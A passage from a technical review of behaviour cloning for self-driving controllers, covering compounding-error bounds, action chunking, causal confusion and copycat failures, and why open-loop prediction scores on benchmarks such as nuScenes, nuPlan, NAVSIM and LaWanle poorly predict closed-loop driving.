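A clone can reach this limit if it makes all its mistakes at the start of a drive. Suppose it is wrong at the first step in one drive out of ten and never recovers. Over the 1,000 steps of each expert drive, its average error rate is 0.0001. But when the clone itself drives, one drive in ten consists of 1,000 mistakes, so it averages 100 mistakes per drive. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example whose total cost has the same form. Their bound is therefore tight, meaning that nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

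Less extreme cases are still bad. If the same mistakes are spread evenly over the drive and the clone never recovers, it makes about 48 per drive. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It trains on correct previous items but later has to use its own predictions. For example, suppose the sequence is a string of identical bits and a mistake flips the bit. Every later bit is then wrong until a second mistake flips it back. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 mistakes.

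The bound is loose when the clone recovers from its mistakes. If each mistake leads to at most ten bad steps before the clone is back among the expert's usual states, the expected number of bad steps is about 10 × Tε, or one per drive instead of 100. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as an *effective horizon*, meaning how long one mistake can keep having effects. The second clone in the lane-keeping example roughly halves any deviation every half-second, so its effective horizon is short however long the drive.

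The clone may not recover from a mistake even when the expert could. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a good driver on an open road, u may be small. But ε in this bound is the error rate in the states the *clone* reaches, and behaviour cloning does nothing to keep that rate low. DAgger asks the expert for actions in those states, which is why its bound can grow only linearly with T.

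### Why longer drives need not be harder

Long drives may not be inherently difficult to imitate, despite the T² factor. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the horizon may not hurt imitation at all when the controller is trained with log loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's action.

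In a simplified version of the argument, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and engineers choose among a million candidate controllers, one of which matches the expert exactly. They record 1,000 drives and reject every candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. Log loss has the same effect here, because a candidate that gives zero probability to an action the expert took has infinite loss.

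If a candidate would depart from the expert at some point in 2% of drives, the chance that it matches the expert in all 1,000 recordings is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any survives is below 0.2%. The surviving controller therefore almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in more than 98% of drives, regardless of how long the drives are.

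This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound. A controller that makes one mistake in 2% of drives has an error rate of ε = 0.02/T, so T²ε is 0.02T. One factor of T cancels because longer recordings also contain more rows, and the surviving candidate had to match all of them. Whether the other factor remains depends on how the engineers define the cost. The extra cost can reach 0.02T if every step after a departure adds 1, but it is at most 0.02 if a failed drive counts as 1 however long it was meant to last.

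The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The same controller has to make every decision, so that the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the drive. One candidate also has to reproduce the expert exactly. That is plausible when the expert is a program choosing among a few moves, but people don't steer identically each time they meet the same bend, and no network is likely to match a driver exactly.

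### Why continuous steering is different

Even if the driver were perfectly consistent, a learner could not match continuous steering exactly. In an example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the correct action is a smooth function of a number between 0 and 1, and a learner sees n exact samples of it. The learner can get its average error down to about 1/n, but in the worst case the chance that its output is exactly right at a new point is zero. If every inexact action counts as a mistake, then ε = 1 and the bound T²ε becomes T², which is useless.

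Dividing steering into bins makes exact matches possible again, because the clone only has to pick the right bin. But rounding to a bin leaves a small physical error in the steering, and the car still responds to that error.

Simchowitz and colleagues show how fast such small errors can grow. They construct a family of control problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states small, yet its error when in control is at least proportional to:

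the smaller of 1.05^H × (achievable training error) and a fixed ceiling

Here H is the number of steps. At ten decisions a second, the factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 10 seconds of driving (100 steps) and about 17,000 after 20 seconds (200 steps).

The result applies to any *simple* controller. A simple controller has no memory, its average output changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. An ordinary regression network with smooth activation functions is simple in this sense. The result holds for any training method that uses only the recordings, so reinforcement learning on them has the same problem. A different training method could avoid the problem only if it let the learner interact further with the system or the expert.

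The result is surprising because these problems look easy. The systems are *exponentially stable* both when nobody controls them and when the expert does. This means that, after an initial phase, the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y. In the relevant recordings, the expert corrects only y, while x stays at zero. Both systems behave identically in y, and so do their experts.

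The clone learns the right response to y. It must also have some response to x, even though the recordings don't show one. Because the clone is smooth, its response near zero is approximately a constant, a, times x. With one choice of the numbers in the construction, x then changes as follows:

system 1: new x = (1.4 + a) × x

system 2: new x = (−0.9 + a) × x

For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a makes x shrink in both systems. The best compromise is a = −0.25, and x then grows by 15% a step in either system. The experts avoid this problem because each is matched to its own system. The system 1 expert uses a = −1.4 and the system 2 expert uses a = 0.9, and both bring x back to zero in a single step.

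System 1 is stable without control, even though x is multiplied by 1.4 at each step, because x and y normally affect each other and the effect of y pulls x back. When the clone copies the expert's response to y, it cancels this pull and makes the system unstable.

The initial disturbance in x comes from a separate region of the state space, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the clone can only approximate. A small fitting error there causes an error that grows later.

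Simchowitz and colleagues also trained controllers on a system of this kind. As training continued, an ordinary regression clone's loss on held-out data fell while its error in control rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but the errors didn't build up, so random actions eventually did better than any of the learned controllers. Diffusion controllers did better than regression ones, and better still when they executed several actions at a time.

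### Ways out of exponential growth

One way to avoid this problem is to know how the system responds. The proof depends on the learner not knowing which of the two systems it faces. If it knew, it could consider only controllers that keep that system stable. Engineers know a good deal about how a car responds to its steering wheel, so they would immediately reject the third clone in the lane-keeping example.

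Another is to record more of the states around the expert's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert reliably brings the system back and the recorded states are spread out enough, the error of a plain, smooth clone grows at most in proportion to the horizon. This holds even if the system would be unstable without control. In the lane-keeping example, a few recordings of the expert correcting half-metre offsets would rule out both bad clones.

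The third is to use a richer controller. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a one-coordinate system in which the necessary correction is, for example, either +1.2x or −1.2x, and the correct sign is unknown. A controller with memory can try one sign and use the result to determine which is right. A controller that alternates between the two will also succeed, because one of them must be right. If x starts at 0.01, a wrong first correction raises it to 0.024, and the next correction takes it to zero.

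Memory, state-dependent randomness or sharp changes in output can help a controller even when the expert always acts the same way, although a car shouldn't alternate between opposite steering corrections. This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues, in the robot benchmarks described earlier, found benefits from multi-step methods that had little to do with disagreement between demonstrators.

None of these richer controllers is a general solution if the system is unstable without control. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems where the error of every method that learns only from the expert's recordings grows as fast as 2^H, up to a ceiling. The construction needs more state coordinates for longer horizons.

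The three theoretical results differ because they measure error differently and make different assumptions:

| Result | Measure of error | Main assumptions | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Share of wrong actions in the expert's states | Each step has a limited cost | Cost grows with T² at worst |
| Foster and colleagues | Log loss over whole drives | A candidate can match the expert exactly, and the same controller acts at every step | None, if a failed drive has a fixed cost |
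| Simchowitz and colleagues | Distance between the clone's actions and the expert's | Simple clone, unknown system, narrow recordings | Exponential growth at worst, up to a ceiling |

A controller that outputs steering is closest to the last row, because its actions are continuous. But exponential growth is a worst case, found in problems that were designed to produce it, so it doesn't predict how errors will grow for an ordinary car on an ordinary road. For a particular clone, testing whether it returns to the lane after starting half a metre off centre or pointing slightly the wrong way is more informative than the horizon.

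### Executing several actions before looking again

A clone can sometimes do better by observing the road less often. In *action chunking*, the controller predicts a short sequence of actions and executes several of them before using a new observation. New observations allow the controller to correct errors, but an imperfect clone may react to them wrongly and make the errors worse.

Suppose, for example, that a deviation x shrinks by itself to 0.8x at each step, and the clone adds 0.3x when it should add nothing. If the clone receives a new observation at every step, x is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 each time, and a deviation of 1 cm grows to 9.8 cm in 24 steps.

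Now suppose the clone plans eight actions from each observation, and its plan would suit a slightly different system, in which the deviation would shrink by 30% per step under the clone's control. If it observes a deviation x, its planned actions are 0.3x, 0.21x, 0.147x and so on. These shrink towards zero regardless of how the actual deviation changes, and the real system's own stability reduces the deviation. After eight steps the deviation is about half its original size, and after three such sequences it has shrunk from 1 cm to about 0.12 cm. The clone's reaction to each observation is as wrong as before, but it reacts only three times in 24 steps instead of at every step.

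Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Suppose the system is stable without feedback, the planned sequences would keep some stable system under control, and the sequences are long enough. Then the error in control is at most a constant times the error on the expert's recordings, and that constant doesn't depend on the length of the drive. The sequence length needed grows only with the logarithm of constants describing the system and the controller, so fairly short sequences can be enough.

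The controller has to *execute* the sequence, not just predict it. If the clone in the example plans eight actions but uses only the first before observing again, x again grows by 10% a step. On a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer sequences greatly increased the success rate of controllers trained on 100 demonstrations, while the number of actions predicted mattered less.

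Stability without feedback is hard to achieve in a car. In the lane-keeping example, a car pointing slightly to the left keeps drifting left when the steering output is zero. Sending the first clone's steering commands in groups of eight would not help, because its constant error would remain. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fast low-level controller can supply the missing stability. On a robot arm, the network chooses target positions, and the low-level controller keeps moving the arm towards them. The equivalent in a car would be a planned path and a controller that follows it. This is a reason to prefer paths over raw steering commands, although Zhang and colleagues tested robots, not cars. Where the system remains unstable, they instead change the recordings by adding noise while the expert is in control.

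*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) notes that some robotics studies found chunking crucial, while others found that it made performance worse. One drawback is slower reactions to unpredictable events. At ten decisions a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s covers 16 m in that time. If the vehicle ahead brakes just after the chunk begins, the tracking controller will follow an outdated plan for those 16 m.

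## Inputs that predict the driver's action without causing it

A clone can also fail in situations that its recordings do contain. Some of its inputs, such as the current speed, the previous steering angle or a brake light on the dashboard, result from what the driver did a moment earlier. These inputs predict the driver's next action well because people rarely change what they are doing within a twentieth of a second. But they do not cause the action, and a controller that relies on them can drive very badly.

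### A car that stays stopped

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the log has 20 rows a second. That gives 600 rows of braking at zero speed, then one row in which the light is green and the driver presses the accelerator while the car is still at rest.

A rule that brakes whenever the speed is zero is wrong in one row out of 601. A rule that uses the traffic light but misclassifies 1% of the images is wrong in about six. Training therefore favours the first rule, which also does better on held-out recordings of other red lights. However, a car controlled by the first rule never moves off, while the second rule only occasionally delays the car by a fraction of a second.

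Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the general condition in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. Training favours copying if the share of rows in which copying fails is smaller than the recorded error of the controller that would drive best. Here those figures are 0.17% and 1%.

In the lane-keeping example, the recordings had no information about an off-centre car. Here the log does include the green-light row, but the clone gives more weight to a misleading cue, the car's speed. Speed predicts the action well while a person is driving, because the person sets it in response to the light. Once the clone is driving, its own output sets the speed, so the speed only reflects what the clone has already done. Testing the clone on held-out human driving therefore can't expose the fault, but letting it drive in a rollout can.

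Measuring the error only in rows where the driver changed action is a partial check that requires no rollout. In Wen and colleagues' CARLA experiments, a clone with several past frames did worse than a single-frame clone in those rows and better in all the others.

### Causal confusion

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a camera that sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone can learn to brake when the light is on, and so fail to brake for a pedestrian. The clone drives better if the dashboard is covered, even though it then has less information.

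They tested this idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Each task had two versions, only one of which showed the learner the expert's previous action, as an extra number or a symbol on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and learners in both versions reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the learners had to act for themselves, the one that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, it scored lower despite having a lower held-out error.

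De Haan and colleagues also reprint results by Wang and others from driving in the video game GTA V. A controller that received the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it did worse on every driving measure. It averaged 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

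Statistics alone may not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock its way up a hill, the two inputs the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its action. The previous action, which the expert didn't use, shared 0.65 bits. A standard remedy is to check what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs was a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the car's new position and speed.

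### The copycat problem

Hiding the previous action is not enough if the controller can infer it from other inputs. Two successive camera frames show roughly how the car is moving, and so what the driver was doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous action.

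They looked for this copying in six simulated robots, whose controllers received joint positions from two successive moments. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. If the clone was copying, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the squared prediction error for the clone was one-eighth of the expert's. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started moving from rest. Clones whose actions were more predictable also tended to earn lower scores, though a correlation across six robots is modest evidence.

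### NoCrash and the inertia problem

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues looked for the same fault in city traffic in their 2019 study *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They built a test called NoCrash in the CARLA simulator. The car has to reach a goal within a time limit, and the drive fails at the first collision above a set force. Running a red light does not in itself end the drive. The test uses 25 routes for each traffic level (empty, regular and dense), in a training town and a new one. Two of the six kinds of weather appear only in testing.

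The expert was a program that read the simulator's true state. It produced 100 hours of driving, and most experiments used 10 of them. The controller received one image, the car's speed and a turn command. It was a deeper version of the 2017 command-switched controller, also trained to predict the car's speed from the image.

The table shows the percentage of drives completed:

| Controller | Training conditions: empty | Regular | Dense | New town and weather: empty | Regular | Dense |
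|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 version | 79 | 60 | 21 | 24 | 13 | 2 |
| Deeper network | 92 | 72 | 28 | 66 | 54 | 13 |
| Deeper network with speed prediction | 97 | 83 | 42 | 90 | 56 | 24 |

The best controller drove nearly as well in a new town as in its training town when the streets were empty, but in dense traffic it failed most drives even in the training town.

One common failure was the *inertia problem*, in which the car stopped, for example at a red light, and did not start again. Codevilla and colleagues counted a drive as failing this way if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, which ranged over 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, including dense traffic and the new town, 10 hours gave the best results overall. Codevilla and colleagues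 blame a lack of variety. The extra hours came from the same small town and mostly repeated behaviour that was already common.

Results also depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Across 12 training runs, the success rate varied by up to 42% in dense traffic and 23% in the empty town. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cut the variation to 4% in the empty town but only to 38% in dense traffic. Of two controllers that differed only in their seed, one was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time.

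This makes the 14-point gain from speed prediction in dense traffic less certain, because another seed could change the result by more than 14 points. The gain is more convincing in the empty new town, where the success rate rose from 66% to 90%.

### Is this a causal problem?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that these failures are caused by distribution shift. In de Haan and colleagues' account, the previous state and action influence both the misleading input and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner can observe both the previous state and action, so plain cloning would learn the right response given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to match the expert. In practice some error remains, concentrated in situations that the clone's own actions keep bringing back.

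They divide imitation problems into three kinds:

| Kind | Can the network match the expert? | Does the expert visit the clone's states? | Worst extra cost of cloning | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None, given enough data | More recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | A simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | T²ε | An expert who answers queries |

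As before, T is the horizon, u is the cost of one wrong action and ε is the error rate on the recordings. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone is in a state to how often the expert is.

Suppose the expert spends 0.1% of its time stopped at a green light, and a clone that gets stuck spends 50% there. Then C is at least 500. If C is exactly 500, with T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 1, the first bound is 1,000 × 500 × 0.0001 = 50 extra mistakes per drive, compared with 100 from T²ε.

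Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, which runs the clone in a simulator to estimate these ratios, then weights the recorded rows by them. The green-light rows would count 500 times as much as before. In theory, the extra error then grows only in proportion to T, if the network fits the reweighted rows well and the ratio estimates are accurate.

This explanation fits the stopped car. The traffic light is visible in the camera image, so the cause is not hidden. A hundred hours of the same expert's driving contain about the same proportion of green-light rows as ten hours, so it makes sense that more data did not fix the inertia problem. It is less clear why the problem got worse.

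Their experiments support the narrower point that some reported failures may have been due to poor training. Plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most of seven standard control tasks, scoring 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper, for example. They also report reasonable results from repeating some of de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimisation and different networks. But they did not test ALICE on driving, and none of the seven tasks involves driving in traffic.

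Spencer and colleagues accept that a cause the learner can't observe would be a real causal problem, and that unlimited data would not solve it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the brake-light example as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. Whether that is right depends on whether the car's sensors detect the hazard. The camera may show a pedestrian but miss a motorcycle that the driver saw only in the mirror, in which case the car may need another camera.

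### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input, but it may also carry information the controller needs. Wen and colleagues' 2021 study measured this on NoCrash in dense traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input:

| Training method | Success with speed | Success without speed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several past frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
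| Past frames randomly blanked out in training | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Past frames, previous-action information removed | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| Past frames, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Past frames, extra weight where copying fails | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Removing the past frames helped when the controller also received the car's speed. Without the speed, the single-frame controller hardly worked, because one image does not show how fast the car is moving. A sensible rule is to drop past frames only if the remaining inputs supply the information those frames would have provided.

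*Speed prediction* keeps the speed input but makes the image layers learn visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. It adds little work, since the log already contains the speed. It only partly solves the problem. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars get stuck, and all the controllers in this table used speed prediction too.

The *extra weight* in the last row comes from a small network that predicts each action from earlier actions alone. Where it predicts badly, the driver was probably reacting to something, so those rows count more in training. Preparing the weights takes less than 15 minutes. Weights that are too large may cause the car to fail to keep its lane, and mislabelled rows could also receive large weights.

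The 2020 method removes information about the previous action from the controller's internal features. It trains a second network to predict the previous action from those features, while training the controller to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the features can keep information that the two actions share. The method raised the Hopper score from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780, but Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement with images.

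In their own remedy, *targeted intervention*, de Haan and colleagues first train one network with inputs switched off at random, so that it can work with any subset. They then let it drive with different subsets and use linear regression to estimate how each input affects the score. The final controller keeps the inputs that the regression links to higher scores. On the two simple control tasks, this took tens of drives. With a real car, some of those drives would use badly chosen inputs.

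The method also needs inputs that each represent a separate quantity, which camera pixels do not. De Haan and colleagues first compressed game screens into 30 or 50 numbers, which lost some performance. In a second version, an expert labels states where policies using different subsets of the inputs choose different actions. This version needed far fewer queries than DAgger on the simple tasks but did not work on the Atari games. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids expert queries by varying the starting state to find inputs that can safely be masked. The paper tests this on two small control systems, not on driving.

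### Findings from 2025 and 2026

How much a clone copies its previous actions depends partly on the type of controller. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that regression clones of robot-arm demonstrations relied too much on their previous actions, while diffusion clones relied on them too little. They trained the diffusion controllers to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones, and average success roughly tripled. This is nearly the opposite of the 2020 remedy, so measuring how predictable a clone's actions are from its earlier ones would help in choosing between the two.

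*BPP* (2026) notes that besides learning to copy, a robot controller can learn other irrelevant patterns from long histories. It uses a vision-language model to select a few important past frames.

*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct new evidence for cars. It reports that Diffusion Planner, a cloned planner, loses nearly 10 points in closed-loop tests when given extra inputs about the car's own motion. The same kind of input helps the paper's own controller, which learns by driving in a simulator, with a reward for staying close to the human's recorded position and speed. With the same network design, cloning scored 32.4 and this closed-loop training scored 86.5 on a test with reacting traffic. False cues are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since practice in a simulator also teaches a controller to correct ordinary drift. The best cloned planner,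 which had a different design, scored 83.3.

Getting stuck is still common among weaker controllers. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) measured how long eight driving models stood still in the Bench2Drive test, and the results ranged from 7% to 48% of the time. Some of that is ordinary waiting, because a rule-based driver that completed 91% of its routes stood still for 20% of the time. The two models with the lowest driving scores, UniAD and VAD, stood still for 46% and 48%. *Comfortably Stuck* did not test whether the inertia problem was the cause.

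## Why accurate predictions do not ensure good driving

Open-loop tests are the easiest way to evaluate a cloned controller, but several studies since 2023 have found that controllers with good open-loop results can still drive badly.

### What an open-loop test can detect

An open-loop test can catch a faulty camera input or a new model version that performs worse than the last. The test uses real sensor readings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop simulation, which takes hours per model in CARLA.

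The usual score for a planned path is the *average displacement error*:

error = (1/n) Σ (distance between the planned and recorded positions at time tᵢ)

A low prediction error does not show that the controller can recover from its own mistakes. Guan and colleagues add that other road users in the recording cannot react to what the controller does, and that closed-loop performance also depends on the tracking controller, which an open-loop test leaves out.

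Distance scores also do not measure how jerky a plan is. Suppose a plan has one point every half-second, each 0.3 m to the left of the human's path. The error is 0.3 m, and the car drives slightly to the left. The error is the same if the points alternate between 0.3 m to the left and 0.3 m to the right, but following them would take sideways accelerations of about 1.2/0.5² = 4.8 m/s², roughly half the acceleration of gravity.

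*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a way to repair such plans before they reach the tracking controller. The method keeps the plan's end point and the car's past movement fixed and corrects the path between them. It needs no retraining and won a closed-loop contest in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recordings. Part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results may therefore come from the shape of the plans.

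### Predicting a drive without cameras

Many driving models were first compared on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short drives, mainly in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera input, using only the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a turn command. Its average error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, a camera-based model, although Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy.

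Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the comparison without the recent positions, which the camera models did not receive. They also measured how often a planned path touched the edge of the road:

| Planner | Average error | Plans touching the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
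| No camera, car's own motion | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD, cameras and car's own motion | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD, cameras and car's own motion | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| UniAD, cameras without the motion inputs | 1.03 m | 1.9% |

The car was going straight in 73.9% of the data, where its current motion nearly determines its position three seconds later. VAD's average error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m when Li and colleagues gave it blank images, but rose to 3.19 m when they halved its speed input. VAD had apparently learned to extrapolate the car's motion, much like the clones that copied the driver's previous action.

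Whether a change counts as an improvement also depends on the score used. UniAD has an optional final step that moves its plan away from other road users. According to Li and colleagues, this step lowered the collision rate of its plans from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of plans touching the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

nuPlan allows both kinds of test on the same recordings. It contains 1,300 hours of real driving and a simulator that gives planners the true map and the true positions of other road users, so errors in perception play no part. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored planners from 0 to 100 on how well they predicted the human's path and on how well they drove:

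| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Neural network | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Neural network | 82 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Neural network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, choosing among 15 simulated plans | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a network adjusting later points | 84 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than twenty years old, follows the centre of a lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In one scene it got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was driving, it extrapolated its own small errors and left the road.

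For a version of PDM-Open that did not receive the lane's centre line, adding two seconds of the car's past motion as input raised the open-loop prediction score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop driving score from 51 to 38.

PDM-Hybrid's network doubled the open-loop score without affecting how the car drove. The network changes only the points of a plan that are more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's tracking controller uses only the first two seconds.

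IDM still scored 76 and PDM-Open 50 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. IDM's lead here therefore does not depend on simulated traffic that follows a similar rule, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns may give it an unfair advantage.

### Scoring the plan instead of the distance

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as fast and still informative, and attributes the poor results to the choice of test data and metrics. *NAVSIM* (2024) changed both. It removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. That rule scored 79% before the filtering and 22% after it, while the human driver's score rose from 91% to 95%.

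A simulated car follows each four-second plan, and the score is:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and has no other fault scores 11/12, or 0.92, however far it is from the human's path. A plan that leaves the road scores 0. A network without cameras scored 66%, compared with 83% to 84% for the camera-based models, so this test largely fixed the problem seen on nuScenes. The test still gives the controller no feedback after its first plan, so Yang and colleagues class it as open-loop.

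*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) explains that the extra views in NAVSIM's second version are rendered in advance from up to 2 m to either side of the human's later position. Views closer to where the controller's first plan ended count for more. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against 70% for a single stage. However, the comparison used nuPlan, where the planners did not need cameras. The headings and past movements at the displaced positions also come from human drives, so they may not resemble those of a car that has drifted through its own errors.

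Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight methods, and these also support NAVSIM. The methods' ranking on NAVSIM was close to their ranking on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order). The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where it lost points because its caution made it drive slowly. The rank correlation between plain distance error and Bench2Drive, across seven methods, was −0.36, which was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

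Even when two benchmarks rank methods similarly, the scores may not show how well a car drives. The eight methods scored from 83 to 94 on NAVSIM and from 46 to 89 on Bench2Drive. The sample is small, and a method's two scores may come from differently trained versions. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across families. Open-loop tests are therefore more reliable for comparing versions of one controller than for comparing different designs.

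### LaWanle: can the car make a turn?

LaWanle, published in November 2026, tests the same trained networks in both ways. Gao and colleagues took 269 roughly right-angled turns that human drivers had made from three simulators that rebuild real streets from driving logs (57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM). Six released models drove the turns, and each HUGSIM turn had eight slightly different starts.

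A turn failed if the car caused a collision, left the road, did not take the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. Running a red light did not count as a failure, and turns spoiled by another vehicle were excluded.

Four of the six models had NAVSIM scores. On 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human was turning, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded, meaning that they turned at least half as far as the human and broke none of NAVSIM's main rules. In closed loop, these four models passed 36% of the turns on average, even though the rule for passing was looser. The average for all six models was also 36%.

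| Driver | NAVSIM v2 score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The human figures come from replaying the original drives. The failures on HUGSIM were collisions with inserted vehicles that the replay could not react to. On Odyssey, a corner of the car crossed the mapped road edge by less than 0.8 m.

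On AlpaSim, the four models with NAVSIM scores ranked in the reverse of their NAVSIM order. This does not establish a general rule, because garage was developed on AlpaSim, the other three had similar results, and WA-JEPA led on both NAVSIM and HUGSIM.

Leaving the road accounted for 38% to 48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator, while at-fault collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about 10%. On HUGSIM, the most common failure was not taking the turn for WA-JEPA and DrivoR, and stalling for Alpamayo 1.5. On Odyssey, the models did not reach 16% to 40% of the turns, usually because the simulator had ended the drive after the car left its route.

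NAVSIM misses these problems partly because about half of its turning samples start with the car already in the turn, so the controller only has to keep turning. Even at the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds and can score almost as high as one that turns. A version of garage without route information scored less than half a point lower on NAVSIM, but its pass rate on turns in closed loop was 7 to 29 percentage points lower.

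Some of the models had also learned to rely on the wrong inputs. At T-junctions, changing WA-JEPA's command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. The images in its training data nearly always showed which way the car was about to turn, so the model could usually predict the turn without the command.

DrivoR followed commands to turn mainly at low speed, because human drivers have usually slowed down by the time they turn. Gao and colleagues reran 110 HUGSIM turns that it had missed, inputting a speed of 2 m/s although the car was going faster. It then took 63 of the turns and passed 33. Overstating the speed by the same amount rescued only one.

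### Small heading errors inside the junction

Every HUGSIM turn had eight starts, so Gao and colleagues could pair successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same turn. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. The approach to the junction did not explain the difference, since the models had usually corrected any initial error in heading or speed by 10 m before the junction. Five metres into the junction, the failing car was further off the human's heading than the successful car in 82% of the pairs.

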